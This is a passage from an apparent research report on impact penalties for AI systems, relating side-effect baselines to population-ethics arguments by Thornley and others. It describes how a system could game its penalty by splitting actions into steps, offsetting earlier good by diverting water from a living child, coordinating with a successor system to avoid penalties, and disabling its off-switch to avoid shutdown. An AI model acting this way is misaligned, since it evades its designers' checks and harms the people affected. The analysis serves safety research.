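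Counting a missing agent at some fraction u of its welfare doesn't help. Both two-step actions then score 8u, but matching their one-step scores would require u = 5/8 for the draw-down and u = 0 for the repairs. When the system imposes the freeze, the next child could still be Dee or Eve, and the freeze gets the same score either way.

The penalty of 8 also gives the system no reason to lift the freeze, because a later birth doesn't reduce a penalty it has already received. Similarly, under the stepwise baseline, the robot that opened the front door gained nothing by closing it again.

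The narrow restriction also has a two-step loophole. Suppose the system draws the water down and schedules noisy pumping for the following month. If it did nothing more, the noise would lead to Dee being born instead of Cy, so the penalty for this step has no term for Cy. The system then cancels the pumping before the month begins, so it never pays for pumping at night. Cy is born with 3 instead of 8, but the second step's baseline doesn't contain him, so he has no term there either. The total penalty is 0, while reaching the same outcome in one step gives a penalty of 5.

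Splitting an action into steps can't lower the either-world count, as long as each step's baseline is the world that the previous step would have led to. An agent's falls along the way always add up to at least its overall fall. For example, an agent that falls from 8 to 0 and then rises to 3 has an overall fall of 5, but the steps count a fall of 8.

### Which penalties don't depend on the steps?

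Suppose a penalty gives the same total however the designer divides an action. The penalty for going from world A to world C must then equal the penalty for going from A to B plus the penalty for going from B to C, whatever B is. Only one kind of formula does this:

penalty(A to C) = F(A) − F(C)

where F gives each world a single number. (To see why, choose any world O and let F(A) be the penalty for going from A to O. Going from A to O by way of C must cost the same, so the penalty from A to C is F(A) − F(C).)

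If F is total welfare, action D gets a penalty of 3 in one step. In two steps, the freeze gets a penalty of 8 and lifting it gets −5, which also total 3. But a negative penalty is a reward, so the system is now rewarded for every improvement. A designer who wants to prevent gains from cancelling losses at every step has to accept that the total penalty can depend on how the action is split.

### Thornley's dilemma

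Philosophers have found a similar problem in theories about which choices are permissible. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues against every view on which, other things being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. He divides these views by what they imply about a choice between creating Amy, whose life would be barely good at a welfare of 1, and creating Bobby, who would have 100. Narrow views allow us to create Amy, while wide views require us to create Bobby.

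Against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both people with a welfare of 10. He considers what a narrow view could then allow, and finds each answer implausible:

- *We may still create only Amy.* But creating both is better for Amy, adds only a good life, and leaves the two equally well off. A defender could object that it harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, not a reason to create Amy alone, since Bobby then doesn't exist at all.
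- *We may create both.* This lowers Bobby from 100 to 10 for the sake of one more mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism, which critics often accuse of sacrificing people to create more people, forbids this, because the total falls from 100 to 20. A defender could say that Bobby's existence depends on our choice. Thornley replies that it is still important not to make him worse off.
- *We may create only Bobby.* Adding an option that is wrong to choose has then made it wrong to create Amy, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry. When the waiter mentioned that there was also cherry, he switched to blueberry. A defender could say that Amy now has a complaint, because she could have had 10. But creating Bobby instead does nothing for Amy.

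A penalty with a fixed baseline avoids the Morgenbesser problem, because a new option doesn't change the scores of the others. The narrow restriction still has trouble with the three options. If the baseline contains nobody, all three score 0 and the task reward decides between them. If the baseline contains Bobby with 100, creating both Amy and Bobby gets a penalty of 90, but replacing Bobby with Amy gets a penalty of 0, so the system is penalized less for preventing Bobby's existence than for letting him live less well.

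### Two levers

Thornley argues against wide views by splitting the original choice in two. We first decide whether to create Amy, and then whether to create Bobby. A person-affecting view allows either choice at each step, considered on its own. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we bring about the outcome that a wide view forbids when we have to choose between them.

Thornley imagines two levers that control who exists. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and Bobby will exist unless we pull the right lever. If someone ties the levers together, we can only pull both or neither, and a wide view forbids pulling both.

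The matched penalty has the same problem under the stepwise baseline. Pulling the tied levers replaces Bobby's 100 with Amy's 1, for a penalty of 99. Pulling them one at a time adds Amy and then removes Bobby, so the formula never compares the two. The total is 0 if the formula ignores unpaired agents and 100 if it counts missing ones. The order of the steps doesn't matter, so a system can create the replacement before it prevents the original.

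Thornley proves that a wide view can't avoid the problem without letting something seemingly irrelevant matter:

1. When the levers are tied together, pulling both is wrong.
2. If it doesn't matter whether they are tied, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate. So once we have pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
3. If past choices don't matter either, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never touched the left one.
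4. But pulling the right lever is just declining to create Bobby, which every person-affecting view allows.

A wide view must therefore let permissibility depend on whether the levers are tied or on what we chose earlier. If earlier choices matter, a friend who wants advice about having a child has to tell us about their past decisions. If they had a less happy child decades ago, they may now be obliged to have a happier one. If they once declined to have a very happy child, they might now be forbidden to have a slightly less happy one, even if that child's life would be wonderful.

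Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. *The sequence argument against the procreation asymmetry* also concludes that it is good to make happy people. This would support counting missing agents in the penalty. However, Bobby's case still scores 99 with tied levers and 100 with separate ones, because the formula ignores the small gain of creating Amy.

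### Replies to the lever argument

Olle Risberg suggests that tying the levers matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Thornley responds with a case in which we choose between four buttons, which create only Amy, only Bobby, both, or neither. Since all four options are available, Risberg's reply allows us to create only Amy. Thornley thinks this goes against the spirit of a wide view, because we could have created only Bobby by pressing a different button.

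Another reply is that it matters what we knew. In the discussion of *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024), a forum version of the paper, one reader imagines a man with two batches of sperm, each enough for one child. One batch will produce a child who is blind in one eye. If he knows about both and wants one child, using the defective batch seems wrong. But if he believes the good batch is lost, he does nothing wrong by using the defective one. When the laboratory later finds the good batch, he may decide that one child is enough, and on this view he has only had bad luck.

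Thornley responds by supposing that we know about both choices in advance. If we decline to create someone with welfare 101, then decades later the reader's view seems to forbid us from creating someone with welfare 100. Thornley also considers views on which it matters whether we intended all along to decline the second birth, but doubts that intentions affect what is permissible.

A wide view could instead hold that creating only Amy is wrong as long as creating only Bobby is still possible. Once Amy exists, that is no longer possible, and we may decline to create Bobby. This view works much like the stepwise baseline, which takes the present situation as given. It has the same weakness for a designer, because a system can remove the better option first and then act as if that option had never been available.

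Thornley's best argument against considering past choices starts from the question of whose sake we would have to create Bobby for. It can't be Amy's, since nothing we do now affects her. If it is for Bobby's sake or nobody's, the reason applies just as much if Amy never existed. This objection is serious for a moral theory that is supposed to be about people, but less so for a side-effect penalty, which is meant to measure what a system has changed. We already accept that whether a system broke a vase depends on what it did earlier.

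### Comparing with a world in which the system never acted

The initial inaction baseline removes the two-step loophole, because it still contains Cy when Dee is born. The designer can penalize the system at each step only for the change in its distance from the baseline. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal of this kind, in which the total penalty depends only on the final state. If missing agents count and there is no discounting, the freeze adds 8 to the penalty and lifting it subtracts 3. If the formula ignores unpaired agents, the freeze adds nothing and lifting it adds 5. The total is 5 in both cases. This method fits the formula for penalties that don't depend on the steps, with F equal to minus the distance from one fixed world.

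But the fixed world becomes less useful as the two populations diverge. Suppose the system made the repairs years ago, and Eve now lives in the town with an expected lifetime welfare of 12. If a new action lowers this to 8, she loses 4 relative to the stepwise baseline. The initial baseline doesn't contain Eve, so the matched penalty compares her with Cy, who would have had 8, and her loss adds nothing to the penalty. If the designer gives half weight to losses measured against a counterpart, any loss that takes Eve below 8 is also halved, even though she is a living child.

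The system may even reduce its penalty by taking water from Eve. Suppose it has also made a mistake that lowers Ann's lifetime welfare from 10 to 8, for a penalty of 2. If it diverts enough water from Eve to Ann to give them 10 each, neither is worse off than her counterpart in the initial baseline, and the penalty falls to 0. With β = 1, the system would give up as much as 2 units of task reward to undo part of the good that the repairs did. Under the stepwise baseline, diverting the water would incur a penalty of 2.

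This is a version of offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest relying on the task reward to protect what the task achieved. They think this is reasonable because the reward is supposed to specify what the system should do, even if it can't specify everything the system shouldn't do. This works if the reward for the repairs depends on Eve's welfare, but if it depends only on the water level, nothing stops the system from diverting her share.

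*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that both inaction baselines can encourage a system to do nothing in nonlinear environments, where effects aren't proportional to their causes. Births in a town are nonlinear in this way, because small disturbances spread.

A designer could combine the two baselines. When a child is conceived, the penalty would compare the child's expected welfare with that of a counterpart in the initial inaction baseline. After that, it would compare the child's welfare only with that same child's welfare, step by step. The penalty would be 5 when Dee is conceived, even after a freeze, and 4 if the system later lowers Eve's welfare from 12 to 8. This combination was worked out for this report, not taken from the literature. It would still need a forecast of the do-nothing world for as long as the system runs, and a rule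 for children who are never replaced.

### Keeping a record of earlier steps

The system could record each birth it prevents instead of simulating a world in which it never acted. After the freeze, the record would contain an open place with a welfare of 8. When Dee is born, the formula compares her with that entry and gives a penalty of 5. If Eve filled the place instead, there would be no penalty.

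The penalty for an action then depends on the system's history. A newly installed system that lifts another system's freeze has an empty record, so it receives no penalty for Dee's birth, while the system that imposed the freeze would receive a penalty of 5 for lifting it. Two systems, or an old model and its replacement, could therefore each take one of the two steps and avoid the penalty. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep one record for all of them. Reinforcement-learning methods usually assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action, so the record would also have to be part of the state.

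The record can also discourage good births, as in Thornley's case of the friend. If the system once prevented a child with 101, it incurs a penalty of 1 for bringing about a child with 100, but no penalty for leaving the place open. Penalizing the system immediately for the missing child and cancelling that penalty when another is born has the opposite effect. After the freeze, the system can reduce its total penalty by as much as 8 by bringing about a birth, which gives it a reason to persuade the couple to have a child. The designer also has to decide when a place closes, since it would be odd to compare a child born today with one the system prevented fifty years ago.

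### Scoring whole plans

A designer could instead score the freeze and the draw-down as one plan. The plan changes the outcome from Cy with 8 to Dee with 3, so the penalty is 5. But this requires the system to predict what it will do later, and that prediction can be too favourable.

Suppose β is 2, the freeze earns 1 unit of task reward and the draw-down earns 6. A plan to impose the freeze and later lift it, without drawing the reservoir down, leaves the next child with 8. It earns 1 and incurs no penalty. A plan that includes the draw-down would earn 7 but incur a penalty of 10, so the system chooses the first plan. Once the freeze is in place, though, the system plans again from the new situation, where the baseline contains no child. Drawing the reservoir down now earns 6 and, if the formula ignores unpaired agents, incurs no penalty, so the system abandons its original plan.

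At the start, it would have accepted a loss of up to 1 unit to prevent itself from doing this. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* defines time-inconsistency as this kind of willingness, and argues that the stepwise inaction baseline leads to it. A follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the inconsistency to penalties that depend on the best policy available to the system, not to the baseline moving at every step. The basic two-step loophole fits this explanation. Time-consistency doesn't close the loophole, because a system that adds up a separate penalty for each step can plan the freeze and the draw-down in advance and carry out both without changing its mind.

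Assumptions about later actions can change the score a lot. In an example from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), a system will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1 when compared with waiting, because the system could still disable it at the next step. When compared with being shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. Similarly, the freeze looks harmless if the forecast includes the system later lifting it and keeping the reservoir full.

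Philosophers disagree about whether to choose by predicting our later choices or by picking the best plan. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, shows that both methods cause trouble for the view that only the interests of actual people matter. In his example, you can stop, in which case only Alice exists and has 3, or continue to a second choice:

| Choice | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
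| Stop at the first choice | 3 | never exists |
| Continue, then take the first option | 2 | 5 |
| Continue, then take the second option | 4 | 1 |

Suppose you will in fact stop, so only Alice counts at the first choice. If you continued, Bob would count too, and you would take the first option because its total is higher. Alice would then get 2, less than if you had stopped, so if you predict this, you should stop. But the best plan for Alice is to continue and take the second option, which would give her 4. If you start on that plan, Bob counts at the second choice, so under this view you should take the first option, and Alice gets only 2. A penalty that makes a new list of people at each step can have similar trouble, because the people it protects change partway through the plan.

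Under resolute choice, the theory that we should adopt a permissible plan and keep to it, the system would follow its original plan. Thornley accepts that past choices might matter in some cases that motivate this theory, but not in the case of Amy and Bobby. A designer can avoid this philosophical dispute by fixing the plan's baseline for a set period, so that replanning doesn't change the score. Naiff and Goel point out that choosing a policy for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to using an initial inaction baseline over that period. They think this could be a useful compromise, since we often want a system to undo temporary effects, such as an open door. Undoing old changes is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on them.

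For births, the length of the period is hard to choose. If the period is one year, the system can impose the freeze in December and lift it in January, and the formula again counts one missing child and one unrelated newcomer. A period of several decades would catch most such replacements, but by its end many of the town's residents would be absent from the baseline, so the system could take back what it had given them.
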